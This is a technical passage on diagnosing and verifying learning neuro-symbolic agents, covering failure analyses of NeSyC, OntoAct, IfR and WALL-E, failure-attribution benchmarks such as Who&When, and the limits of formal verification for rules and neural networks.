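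An agent can still fail its task after a correct repair. With K1 corrected, the agent may make its pickaxe and then fail because it mistakes coal for iron. The first mismatch has moved from step 3 to step 5, which is good evidence that the repair worked and that the agent has another fault. The reviewer then starts tracing again from the new mismatch.

The answers people give during debugging are worth keeping as tests. In *Interactive Debugging of ASP Programs*, each "yes" from the oracle becomes a positive test case and each "no" a negative one, and later diagnoses have to agree with them. For the crafting agent, one such test would be that it can't make a stone pickaxe with one wood and no stone. If the agent relearns K1 from new records, this test will catch the rule before the agent uses it.

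## What failure analyses of learning agents have found

Tracing usually begins with a failed action, but a faulty rule can also stop an agent from acting at all. Lee and colleagues found this problem when they examined the recorded runs of OntoAct and the rival agents they had rebuilt for comparison. They also found failures caused by missing rules, and others in which an agent had learned the right rule but didn't apply it.

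### An agent that mostly waited

In the altered worlds of Mars, the rebuilt NeSyC spent most of its turns waiting. One cause was the rule that required a tool whatever the player was doing. Since the player starts without tools, the solver found no plan and the agent waited. NeSyC revises its rules only after the game rejects an action, and the game doesn't reject waiting, so the agent started the next turn with the same faulty rule.

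Yet the rule was contradicted from the first turn, because the player was already in a situation that should have been impossible under it. An agent could start correcting its rules without waiting for an action to fail. It could compare them with each new observation and set aside any that the observation contradicts. It could also start a revision whenever a completed search finds no plan.

A stronger language model didn't solve the problem. NeSyC's average score in the altered worlds was 0.89 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.39 percent when Luna reasoned before answering, and 0.84 percent with the more capable GPT-5.6 Terra. With Luna, all five games in each of two worlds ended with a reward of −0.9, the reward for reaching no achievements and losing nine units of health. ReAct, an agent that learns no rules beforehand, scored 7.95 percent with Luna. The two agents differ in other ways, but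 NeSyC would probably have done better without the faulty rules. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a similar result from 10,000 agent runs, in which agents did worse with a poorly specified plan than with no plan.

The damage also depends on how strictly an agent applies its knowledge. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) discusses a Minecraft agent that uses a graph of goals and their prerequisites, which a language model extracted from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. The agent's own model can treat the graph as advice. Citing an earlier evaluation, the paper reports that errors in the graph made the agent perform worse but didn't necessarily make planning impossible. NeSyC's solver, by contrast, applies every rule as absolute, so one false rule can block every plan.

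In the simulated factory, NeSyC failed all 64 tasks in the small and medium plants and waited on all 3,000 turns. Its planner first returned no plan in 47 tasks and a single wait in the other 17. Lee and colleagues don't identify the rules responsible. NeSyC made no mistaken repairs because it made no repairs at all, so they rank an agent on this measure only if it completed at least one repair.

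### The same rules with more information

NeSyC also failed all 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, and all 6,566 of its steps were idle. Here Lee and colleagues could isolate one cause. At the start of a task, the agent couldn't see the objects it needed, and its planner couldn't plan for an object in an unknown place. They repeated the tasks after adding the starting location of every object and the contents of the agent's hands to the first observation. They kept the same learned rules, language model and 49-step limit.

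NeSyC now solved 35 tasks, which means that its rules were good enough for those tasks and that it had failed them earlier because it lacked facts about the current situation. If every failed task used all 49 steps, the averages imply that solved tasks took about nine steps on average.

The results for different kinds of task suggest that the other 99 failures had further causes.

| Task | Share solved with locations disclosed |
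|---|---|
| Put one object somewhere | 75% |
| Put two objects somewhere | 53% |
| Heat an object and put it somewhere | 35% |
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 0% |
| Clean an object and put it somewhere | 0% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 0% |

The agent received the locations in every task, so unknown locations can't explain the zeros. The last three rows account for 70 of the 99 remaining failures. A reviewer might look first for missing or false rules about cooling, cleaning and lamps, but would need the traces to confirm that these caused the failures.

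OntoAct and WALL-E usually found the objects themselves, and disclosing locations raised OntoAct's total only from 132 to 134 and WALL-E's from 129 to 133. The rebuilt NeSyC mainly needed a way to search for objects it couldn't see, so the experiment doesn't show that disclosing locations is the best repair.

### Commands that no rule covered

OntoAct's failures in Mars had a different cause. It issued 363 commands without enough material, all for actions that had no explicit cost rule. None of its 159 commands for actions with such a rule violated it.

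OntoAct's symbolic checker helps explain why there were no violations among the 159, since it blocks any command that breaks a stored rule. A violation would have meant that a stored cost was too low. For example, if a rule listed one wood when the game required two, the checker would have let through a command from a player with one. The result is good evidence that the rules didn't understate the costs the agent faced. But it can't show whether any rule overstated them, because such a rule would only have blocked commands that should have gone ahead.

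For the other 622 commands, the agent had no explicit cost rule to check. The player had enough material for 259 of them anyway, so a missing rule didn't always cause a failure. The right repair is to add cost rules for the actions that lack them, because rewriting the existing rules would change the part that worked.

### Rules that an agent had but didn't apply

IfR, an agent from the team that built Mars, stores what it learns as rules in ordinary language. Lee and colleagues looked for material requirements that both IfR and OntoAct had learned correctly, then counted how often each agent broke them.

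| | OntoAct | IfR |
|---|---|---|
| First choices of command to which a shared requirement applied | 245 | 107 |
| First choices that broke the requirement | 70 (29%) | 20 (19%) |
| Of these, stopped before execution | 70 | 0 |
| Commands issued in breach of the requirement | 0 of 136 | 20 of 107 |

OntoAct's language model proposed forbidden commands at least as often as IfR did, even though its prompt contained the learned conditions. The agents faced different situations, so the 29 and 19 percent aren't a fair comparison of their models. The checker protected OntoAct by returning all 70 forbidden proposals for revision. The agent then chose to gather materials or explore, and 54 of the 70 replacement commands succeeded. The checker also redirected 39 other commands because of the terrain or a missing workstation, which left the 136 in the table.

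All 20 of IfR's commands that violated a rule failed. In 19 of them, the agent was carrying out an earlier plan and didn't consult its language model again before the next step. IfR already had a rule about materials, so instead of another rule, it needs to check the player's inventory against the existing one just before each command. Each failure wasted a turn, after which IfR explained what had gone wrong and chose a different command, which worked 16 times out of 20.

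Leung and colleagues argue that lack of knowledge is not the main cause of failures on long tasks. A language model may correctly describe a diamond pickaxe and still lose track of what it must do first. IfR's 20 violations fit this account, but OntoAct's 363 don't, because its explicit knowledge lacked the cost rules. The best repair therefore depends on the agent, and a general theory of why agents fail can't replace reading the traces.

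### A possible repair that couldn't help

An agent can fail even when a rule gives a correct answer, as a trace of WALL-E in the factory shows. On turn 18 of one task, WALL-E's language model predicted that replacing a locomotive would fail. Under one of the agent's compiled rules, nothing prevented the replacement, so the model changed its prediction to success and the agent replaced the locomotive, which wasn't the cause of the fault. WALL-E made 11 useless repairs and used all 60 turns without fixing the plant.

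Under the rule, the agent could replace the locomotive, but it also needed to know whether replacing it would fix the fault. A reviewer checking the rule for errors might find none. The agent lacked knowledge about causes, or about which earlier repairs had already ruled a cause out. Over 104 factory tasks, WALL-E made 633 repairs to units that had no fault and that it had already tried to repair in the same task. IfR made 280 such repairs and OntoAct made 13.

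Lee and colleagues also recorded whether each agent ever proposed replacing the faulty unit. WALL-E did so in 17 of the 36 medium-sized tasks, so many of its failures probably began with a wrong diagnosis. IfR proposed the right unit in 24 tasks, but it was among the first three proposals in only 4, so IfR needed a better way to rank its proposals. OntoAct proposed the right unit in 32 tasks, and it was among the first three in 25.

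By the end, OntoAct had dropped 19 of the 82 hypotheses that named the faulty unit across all plant sizes. Some of the 19 may have deserved rejection, because a hypothesis can name the right unit but give the wrong conditions. A reviewer would have to read them to find out.

### How far to trust these comparisons

Lee and colleagues designed OntoAct and rebuilt its rivals themselves, so an error in their reconstruction could look like a weakness in a rival's design. The risk varies between agents. WALL-E's published code didn't include its learning and evaluation program for Mars, so they assembled one from the paper, the published prompts and the code for household tasks, and corrected errors in the code. For NeSyC, they followed the published algorithms and connected rule scoring to rule revision, as the paper describes. Their analysis is good evidence that an agent built like NeSyC can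 get stuck, but it can't show how often the original does.

The comparison with IfR also depends on human judgement. Lee and colleagues matched 22 requirements by hand across 14 pairs of rule collections. They accepted a requirement only if it named the material, and if it gave no quantity, they read it as "at least one". These choices are sensible, but Lee and colleagues don't report whether a second person made the same matches. A stricter or looser reading of IfR's sentences could change the figure of 20 violations. The counts of idle turns and of the 363 commands without materials are more reliable, because a program can compute them from the logs and the game's true rules.

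### False beliefs, failed attempts and slips

An ordinary trace doesn't record what a player believed or intended. A player who keeps pushing an object that won't move may be testing an idea or acting on a false belief. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions. They compared 144 completed games by 64 people with 119 successful runs by language-model agents that had extra software for tasks such as memory and planning.

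Liu and colleagues separate three kinds of error. A false belief is a conclusion that the player accepts but the game contradicts, so a tentative guess doesn't count. A failed attempt is one that doesn't achieve the player's stated goal or subgoal. An input slip is an action that differs from the one the player intended, such as a click just outside a button. Liu and colleagues count a false belief as corrected only if the player later replaces that same belief.

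| Error | People: recorded | People: later corrected | Language-model agents: recorded | Language-model agents: later corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 15 | 11 | 593 | 451 |
| Failed attempt | 1,002 | 916 | 822 | 728 |
| Input slip | 136 | 134 | 7 | 6 |

The table doesn't show that people form far fewer false beliefs than language-model agents. As Liu and colleagues point out, the agents write out their conclusions in notes and code, where an annotator can check them, but people leave many of their beliefs unspoken. The correction rates are probably also higher than they would be for all players, because the table covers only successful games and so leaves out false beliefs that made someone give up.

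The label "failed attempt" describes an outcome that can have several causes. In one game, a participant planned to put an orange object in place and then move a yellow one, but moving the yellow object also moved the orange one. Liu and colleagues use this as an example of a planning failure, but the plan failed because the participant didn't know that the objects moved together, which in a learning agent would count as incomplete knowledge. The study does record 79 occasions on which people said they didn't understand a rule and offered no explanation, but this count can't include gaps in knowledge that players hadn't noticed.

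GPT-5.6 Sol helped to label the recordings. One author reviewed its labels for the purpose of the actions, such as pursuing a goal or gathering information, in 30 segments of play and agreed with all of them. Liu and colleagues report no similar accuracy check for the error labels, so this result doesn't support the error counts in the table. Even for the purpose labels, agreement on all 30 segments is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10 percent.

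### Can a language model find the decisive step?

Reading traces takes people a lot of time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it for them. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failures of systems in which several language-model agents work together. The benchmark labels each failure with the agent responsible and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one where correcting a mistaken action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success.

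Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on labeling and were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. The definition describes an experiment, but the experts mostly had to judge its result from the logs.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When the model received the whole log at once, it identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases. It was better at finding the exact step when it received the log one step at a time, but it was still right in only 14.2 percent of cases. On the shorter logs, its choice of step from the whole log was less accurate than random guessing. An approximate answer can still help a human reviewer. On the longer logs, the step it chose from the whole log was within five steps of the experts' choice 43 percent of the time.

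Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. The models found the exact step in 43 to 52 percent of the short logs, which average 9 steps, and in 25 to 39 percent of the long ones, which average 29. GPT-4o, reading step by step, had found it in 15 to 26 percent of the short logs and 7 to 9 percent of the long ones. The percentages suggest that the study used only 28 long logs. If so, the best model found the step in just four more long logs than the worst, which is too small a difference to rank the models reliably.

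Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of the smaller open models. These classifiers found the decisive step in 37 to 48 percent of the short logs, while the models themselves found it in at most 24 percent when asked directly. This suggests that the models represent useful information that is missing from their answers. However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples and the prompted models didn't, so some of the classifiers' advantage may come from learning which steps the experts tended to select.

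Some of the apparent errors may also come from the labels. *DoVer* (2025) reports that uncertain labels in Who&When are a major reason for the low scores. An agent may abandon one approach and try another, and when each attempt contains its own decisive error, no single step is clearly the right answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* instead looks for the origin of a failure, the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. It compares these origins with the decisive steps in 88 Who&When runs and counts a disagreement only when the origin comes after the decisive step.

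Other projects have changed what annotators label. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), annotators mark every action as correct or incorrect. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) looks for all the errors that contributed to the failure and that the system didn't later correct. These labels suit a failure with several causes, such as errors in both K1 and K4, the iron detector.

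*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces a benchmark with complete records of each run and finds that these records significantly improve failure attribution, and that replaying the runs improves it further. The benchmark covers only three systems, but the result supports recording an agent's observations and intermediate results as well as its messages.

Larger collections of failures bring back the problem of who checks the labels. *ReCast* (2026) used three language models to find the root cause of each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766, two of the three agreed on 346, and people reviewed the other 384. About three quarters of the labels therefore rest on agreement between models. The models may share mistakes, as human reviewers can, and language models often choose the wrong step on Who&When. If people reviewed a random sample of the agreed labels without seeing the models'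 answers, their review would give a better idea of how accurate those labels are.

To diagnose a learning agent's failure, a reviewer has to find both the decisive step and what the agent had learned that led to it. In the crafting agent's failed attempt to collect iron, the decisive step is its attempt to make a stone pickaxe without stone. Changing that action would fix one run, but K1 would cause the same failure in the next. The agent acquired the error when it stored K1, which may have been long before the run began. In NeSyC's idle games, the decisive step might be the first wait, and a reviewer would still have to work out which rule had left the agent without a plan.

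## Why automated verification remains hard

A program that could prove a learned item correct would save people many hours of reviewing rules and reading traces. Programs can already prove some useful things about neural-symbolic agents, but proving correctness remains hard because new knowledge usually has no written standard to meet, many different rules fit the same finite record, the calculations can become enormous, and a checker may share the learner's mistakes.

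### No standard for new knowledge

Verification needs a specification. The specification for a program that sorts numbers is obvious. Its output must contain the same numbers as the input, in increasing order. The specification for K1, the pickaxe rule that omits stone, would be a correct list of the materials each tool in the game requires. If the designers had that list, they could give it to the agent. According to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), a system can offer assurances only with respect to given requirements, such as a formal specification that designers write with experts.

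Checking an agent's logic can't establish that what it has learned is true. Renkhoff and colleagues give the example "All animals are birds. All dogs are animals. Therefore, all dogs are birds." A program can confirm that this argument is valid, but the first premise is false.

Testing how well AlphaGo Zero's neural network judges Go positions would require a set of positions with correct judgements attached. But the program, which learned by playing against itself, plays better than people do, so when a human label and the network disagree, nobody knows which is wrong. A computer can't settle the matter by trying every continuation, as it could in noughts and crosses, because Go has too many.

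Still, people often know something about a domain before the agent learns the rest, and a program can check learned items against that.

| Partial standard | What a pass certifies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A safety constraint, such as "never enter lava" | The agent's actions obey the constraint, if its symbols describe the situation correctly | Whether its other knowledge is true and whether it can do its task |
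| A conservation law, such as "crafting creates no new material" | The quantities in the item balance | Whether the item has the right tools, places and other conditions |
| A simulator | The item predicts what the simulator does in the cases tried | Whether the simulator matches the real world |
| Other sources, such as an encyclopedia | The sources agree with the item | Whether the sources are right and up to date |

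A program that checks a conservation law could reject K1 without any recorded failures, because K1 lets an agent with no stone make a stone pickaxe. But the same check would accept a rule that wrongly lets the agent make a pickaxe far from any table, because that rule doesn't violate conservation.

Engineers can enforce safety constraints with a shield, a program generated from a specification in temporal logic. In one design that Renkhoff and colleagues describe, the neural network proposes an action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. In another, the shield removes unsafe actions before the network chooses. Either design can prevent a forbidden action even if the agent's rules contain many errors. But a shield doesn't make the agent useful. The rebuilt NeSyC, which spent most of its turns waiting, would have satisfied any constraint that forbids only particular actions other than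 waiting.

Programs that check facts against other sources work best on well-documented subjects. One tool in the survey tests the claim that Barack Obama is a US citizen by searching open databases for related facts, such as his birthplace. Another attaches dates to facts because some, such as an athlete's club, may change. Checking which storage feeds machine m1 is harder because no public database records it.

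Simulators can test rules about a particular plant, but only as well as they imitate it. Lee and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulators and call OntoAct's checker a step towards auditability, "not a safety guarantee". For automated driving, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes both simulation and real-world testing as essential, even where engineers use formal verification.

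### Many rules fit the same record

Suppose the designers require every pickaxe rule to be a list of conditions that must all hold. The crafting agent's twelve successful attempts shared nine features: the table, the wood and seven others, including stone. A rule that requires any subset of those nine allows all twelve attempts, so 2⁹ = 512 rules fit.

The number grows much faster if rules can also contain "or" and "not". Ten yes-or-no features can describe 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, and a rule could predict success or failure in each. A record of 100 different situations leaves the other 924 undecided, so 2⁹²⁴ sets of predictions fit the record.

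A fact missing from a record may also still be true. Many programs make a closed-world assumption and treat whatever they can't derive as false. OWL 2, a standard language for ontologies, makes an open-world assumption and leaves such statements unknown. *Adding semantics to measurements* (2021) describes one consequence. Engineers who state that a step is the first part of an activity must also state that no other step comes before it, because a reasoner won't assume this. The open-world assumption prevents some false conclusions, but it makes gaps harder to detect automatically because a missing fact doesn't cause a contradiction.

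Learning theory offers a partial answer, provided that the designers limit the possible rules and the agent can test them on random situations. Let |H| be the number of possible rules, m the number of situations tested, and ε an error rate. The probability that some rule fits all m situations but is wrong in at least a share ε of all situations is at most

|H| × (1 − ε)ᵐ

With ten features, there are 1,024 possible lists of conditions. If the agent tests its rules on 200 random situations, the chance that some rule with an error rate of 5 percent or more fits them all is at most 1,024 × 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 4 percent. The bound includes the factor of 1,024 because the agent can choose its rule after seeing the results, so it could pick any bad rule that happens to fit.

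This guarantee covers only situations drawn in the same way as the test cases. An agent's records come from its own behaviour, which is why the crafting agent had twelve attempts with stone and none without it. The guarantee also depends on a fixed vocabulary. Lee and colleagues gave OntoAct its schema in advance and kept the rules of each world fixed while it acted. They leave learning new schemas and revising old knowledge to future work.

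An agent can sometimes cope with a gap in its records by acting. In one type of factory task, the old logs describe destroyed units, supply interruptions and power failures, but the actual fault is a machine set up to make the wrong product, so the agent has to rule out the recorded kinds of fault. In the largest plants, OntoAct solved 91.7 percent of these tasks and IfR solved all of them. But they may not have needed to understand the fault, because replacing a machine also restores its original settings.

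### What computers can and cannot decide

Even with a complete specification, a program would have to work out what follows from the agent's knowledge. The difficulty depends on the language the rules are written in.

First-order logic can express statements about all objects or some objects. A statement is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its symbols. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is valid. The same limit applies to checking whether a rule follows from a knowledge base, because the rule follows exactly when the statement "if the knowledge base is true, then the rule is true" is valid.

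A program can still search for a proof, and a suitable method will eventually find one for any valid statement. If the statement is invalid, the search may never end. (Renkhoff and colleagues write that the method *will* run forever in that case, which is too strong, since it stops on many invalid statements.)

Restricting the language makes the question decidable. In propositional logic, which has no "all" or "some", a truth table can list every case. But the table doubles with each additional statement, so 30 statements need more than a billion rows. If-then rules about a fixed list of objects are often more practical. If the rules can't create new objects or use negation, a program can derive every consequence, and for a fixed set of rules the time grows only polynomially with the number of facts. Many rules about the storages and machines in one factory fit this form.

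Expressive ontology languages lie between these cases. Yevgeny Kazakov proved in 2008 that checking consistency in the logic behind OWL 2 DL, the main decidable version of OWL 2, is complete for nondeterministic double exponential time. The problem is therefore decidable, but the worst cases can be extremely slow. A double exponential such as 2^(2ⁿ) is about 4 billion when n is 5 and about 18 quintillion when n is 6. Real ontologies are often much easier to check. Designers can also use OWL 2 EL, a restricted version that gives up features such as "or" but allows consistency checks in polynomial time. In either version, an ontology can pass the consistency check and still contain false statements.

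Neural networks are hard to verify for a different reason. Many are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If you know which units are on, the network is a linear function that standard methods can check quickly. But 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-hard, a result that Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) cite in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. So no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think none exists.

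Exact methods work for small networks. For larger ones, programs can calculate a range guaranteed to contain every possible output, though it may be too wide. If every output in that range is correct, the proof is sound. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce the incorrect outputs. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) report in *Vehicle* that specialised provers can verify properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. The largest network that anyone had verified entirely in a general-purpose interactive prover had a few hundred neurons.

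### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Because formal methods have these limits, developers may want a second language model to check the first one's proposals. The benefit depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of proposals are wrong and the checker accepts every correct one. If the checker also makes all the same mistakes as the first model, 10 percent of the accepted proposals will still be wrong.

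| | Independent checker | Checker with the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals that it misses | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong and accepted, as a share of all proposals | 2% | 8% |
| Errors among the accepted items | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Proposals that it rejects | 8% | 2% |

If the checker shares the learner's blind spots, it hardly reduces the original error rate of 10 percent. It also rejects fewer proposals, so a team that looked only at the rejection rate would think the learner was doing better. To find out how much the checker misses, the team has to plant known errors or have people review a sample of the accepted proposals.

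Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. The errors of more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies, so buying the checker from another company doesn't guarantee independence. The study covered answers to test questions and hiring judgements, not learned rules, and the 60 percent can't be used directly in the table.

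It is even harder for a model to check its own work. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers to arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning problems, and its performance fell sharply. When a sound external program checked the answers instead, performance improved substantially, and most of the gain remained even when the program's only feedback was to try again. Newer models may judge their own plans better than GPT-4 did, but language models still often choose the wrong step when they look for the cause of a failure.

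The best remedy is a checker that gets its information from another source, such as a solver, the environment or a person. Lee and colleagues tried more capable language models in the medium-sized factory, where OntoAct compares proposals with current readings from the plant. Letting the model reason before answering raised OntoAct's success rate from 83.3 to 97.2 percent and reduced its useless repairs from 2.39 to 0.75 per task. A stronger model without extra reasoning raised success to 100 percent and reduced useless repairs to 0.44. Four rival agents without such a checker still made 7.9 to 13.7 useless repairs per task under these conditions. The agents differ in other ways too, so the checker may not explain the whole difference.

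Symbolic checks can also reduce the number of language model calls. In ALFWorld, OntoAct completed slightly more household tasks than WALL-E with 52.5 percent fewer calls, mostly because WALL-E also uses a model to predict the outcome of each action. However, OntoAct's symbolic checker is only partly independent, because it uses rules generated by a language model. If a false rule passes the admission tests, the checker will enforce it.

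### Testing the parts and the whole

In 2024, Renkhoff and colleagues found that existing methods are partly sufficient for testing the neural and symbolic parts of neural-symbolic systems separately. They also found that some systems need modified or entirely new methods.

DeepProbLog is one of the easier systems to verify automatically. Engineers can test its neural network with programs that search for inputs it gets wrong. Its symbolic part reduces each question to propositional logic, which is decidable. By contrast, the survey found no testing framework that would suit AlphaGo Zero, and the developers of LASER, a system that learns to describe videos, had to build their own checker.

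Another example is an image classifier that uses a graph of related categories to recognise things that were not in its training data. It still worked when researchers added some errors to the graph, but its accuracy was close to chance when the graph was random. The survey concludes that people may not need to check such a graph perfectly, because the network can compensate for errors. This is reasonable when the network makes the final decision, but it would be bad advice for an agent like NeSyC, whose solver treats every rule as absolute.

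Testing the parts separately can also miss a fault in how they connect. Suppose the crafting agent's detector uses "iron" for ore in the ground, and a crafting rule uses "iron" for smelted metal. The detector passes its tests on pictures of ore and the rule passes its tests on metal, but together they make the agent try to craft with ore. The survey found only a few frameworks for testing whole systems and called for more.

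Later reviews suggest that much of this work is unfinished. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) argues that formal verification of robots and similar systems lacks abstractions that both make sense to people and work in proofs. It recommends assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that each part works if certain assumptions hold, then prove that the other parts satisfy those assumptions. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. The open problems they list include formal reasoning at scale with large general-purpose models and checking the explanations that models generate. Xu adds the problem of verifying agents' tool actions.

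The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds a programme on this problem, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. According to *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024), the programme aims to develop robust and trustworthy hybrid algorithms, which could be useful in autonomous systems, intelligence analysis and mission planning. These aims and possible uses aren't evidence that anyone has met the goal.

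### A proof that a car stays on the road

Daggitt and colleagues show how to prove a property of a whole system. Their example is a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road with an error of at most 0.25 metres. A small neural network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity.

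The proof has three parts:

1. Prove that the car stays on the road with any controller that keeps c + 2x − y between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre.
2. Translate this condition into the network's own numbers. The network receives (x + 4)/8 instead of x, so a reading of 3.25 metres becomes about 0.91.
3. Prove that the trained network satisfies the translated condition.

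The bound of 1.25 comes from the car's equations of motion. The car's next position equals c + 2x − y, plus terms for the sensor errors and the change in the wind. The expression c + 2x − y contributes less than 1.25 metres in either direction, the sensor errors at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind at most 1. The car is therefore still on the road, less than 3 metres from the centre. The next reading is then less than 3.25 metres from the centre, so the same argument applies to the following step.

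The middle part of the proof is unexpectedly awkward because provers for neural networks can't handle every kind of translation, while general-purpose provers struggle with networks that have thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Engineers usually write the same condition three times, to train the network, verify it and prove the system safe, and then have to judge informally whether the versions match. The Vehicle tool generates all three from one specification. The road example is simple, but it shows that a proof can cover both a neural network and the program around it.

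### Proofs about probable symbols

Manginas and colleagues verify systems in which a neural network gives each symbol a probability and a symbolic part reasons with these probabilities. In their driving example, one network estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake for a red light or a car in front.

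Suppose the networks give a probability of 0.6 to a red light, 0.8 to a car in front, 0.7 to braking and 0.3 to accelerating. Braking always satisfies the rule, while accelerating satisfies it only if the road is clear. The probability that the system obeys the rule is therefore

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.724

The verifier then checks whether this figure stays above 0.5 if every pixel can change slightly. Suppose such changes could move braking anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, accelerating from 0.2 to 0.4, a red light from 0.5 to 0.7 and a car in front from 0.7 to 0.9. A quick method takes the worst value of each, which gives 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606, so the picture passes. The true minimum is 0.612, because accelerating has a probability of 0.4 when braking has 0.6. The quick method ignores this connection, so it can underestimate the minimum but never overestimate it.

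Finding the exact minimum can require trying both ends of the range for each of n symbols, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, and adding up the probabilities of all the ways to satisfy the rules for each combination. Manginas and colleagues classify the problem as NP^#P-hard, which would make it harder than ordinary NP problems, as far as anyone knows. But their argument is informal. It describes the work that the obvious method has to do, which doesn't rule out a faster one. Their practical solution is to compile the rules once into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, attach it to the neural networks, and calculate ranges through the whole system.

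In a test on sums of handwritten digits, the quick method was far faster than using a solver to handle the symbolic part exactly, and only slightly less precise. With five digits and pixel changes of up to 0.001, it proved 76.67 percent of the sums robust, compared with 78.31 percent for the solver. With changes of up to 0.01, the solver couldn't complete a single five-digit problem in 72 hours.

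On real dashcam pictures, each check took about 0.09 seconds, but the results depended heavily on the size of the changes.

| Largest change to any pixel | Pictures proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

The calculated ranges may be too wide, so the last row doesn't mean that a change of 0.001 would make the system break the rule in every picture. But these changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as usual, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital photograph. Rain or a dirty lens changes a picture far more. Manginas and colleagues expect training the networks specifically for verification to allow proofs about larger changes.

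### What the proof takes for granted

Even a proof that covered much larger changes to the picture would be about the network's symbols rather than the road. Suppose the traffic light is red but the detector misses it, assigning a probability of 0.05 to a red light and 0.05 to a car in front. The other network accelerates with a probability of 0.95. The system then calculates that it obeys the rule with a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 91 percent, while the car drives through the red light. If small changes to the picture make no difference, the verifier will certify this mistake as robust.

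The car on the windy road avoids the problem because its symbols are measurements, so engineers can test the sensor against a tape measure and include its maximum error in the proof. But nobody has an equation for which arrangements of pixels show a red light, so nobody can write the assumption that a detector recognizes red lights correctly in a form that a prover could check. Verifiers instead test whether the detector's output stays the same when particular pictures change slightly.

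*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) lists formal verification among the uses of neural-symbolic systems that depend on high-quality concepts. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* reports that models with visible reasoning shortcuts matched the accuracy of purely neural ones but were more vulnerable to attacks that make small, deliberate changes to their inputs.

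A team can still use the proof by treating correct grounding as an assumption and measuring how often it holds. Suppose engineers prove that the car brakes whenever its "red light" symbol is true. People then label 300 randomly chosen pictures of red lights, and the detector recognises every one. Even with no misses in 300 pictures, the error rate could be as high as about 1 percent, so the proof and the sample together support the claim that the car brakes for at least about 99 percent of red lights in similar conditions. If the car moves to a city with different traffic lights, the proof still holds, but people have to label a new sample.
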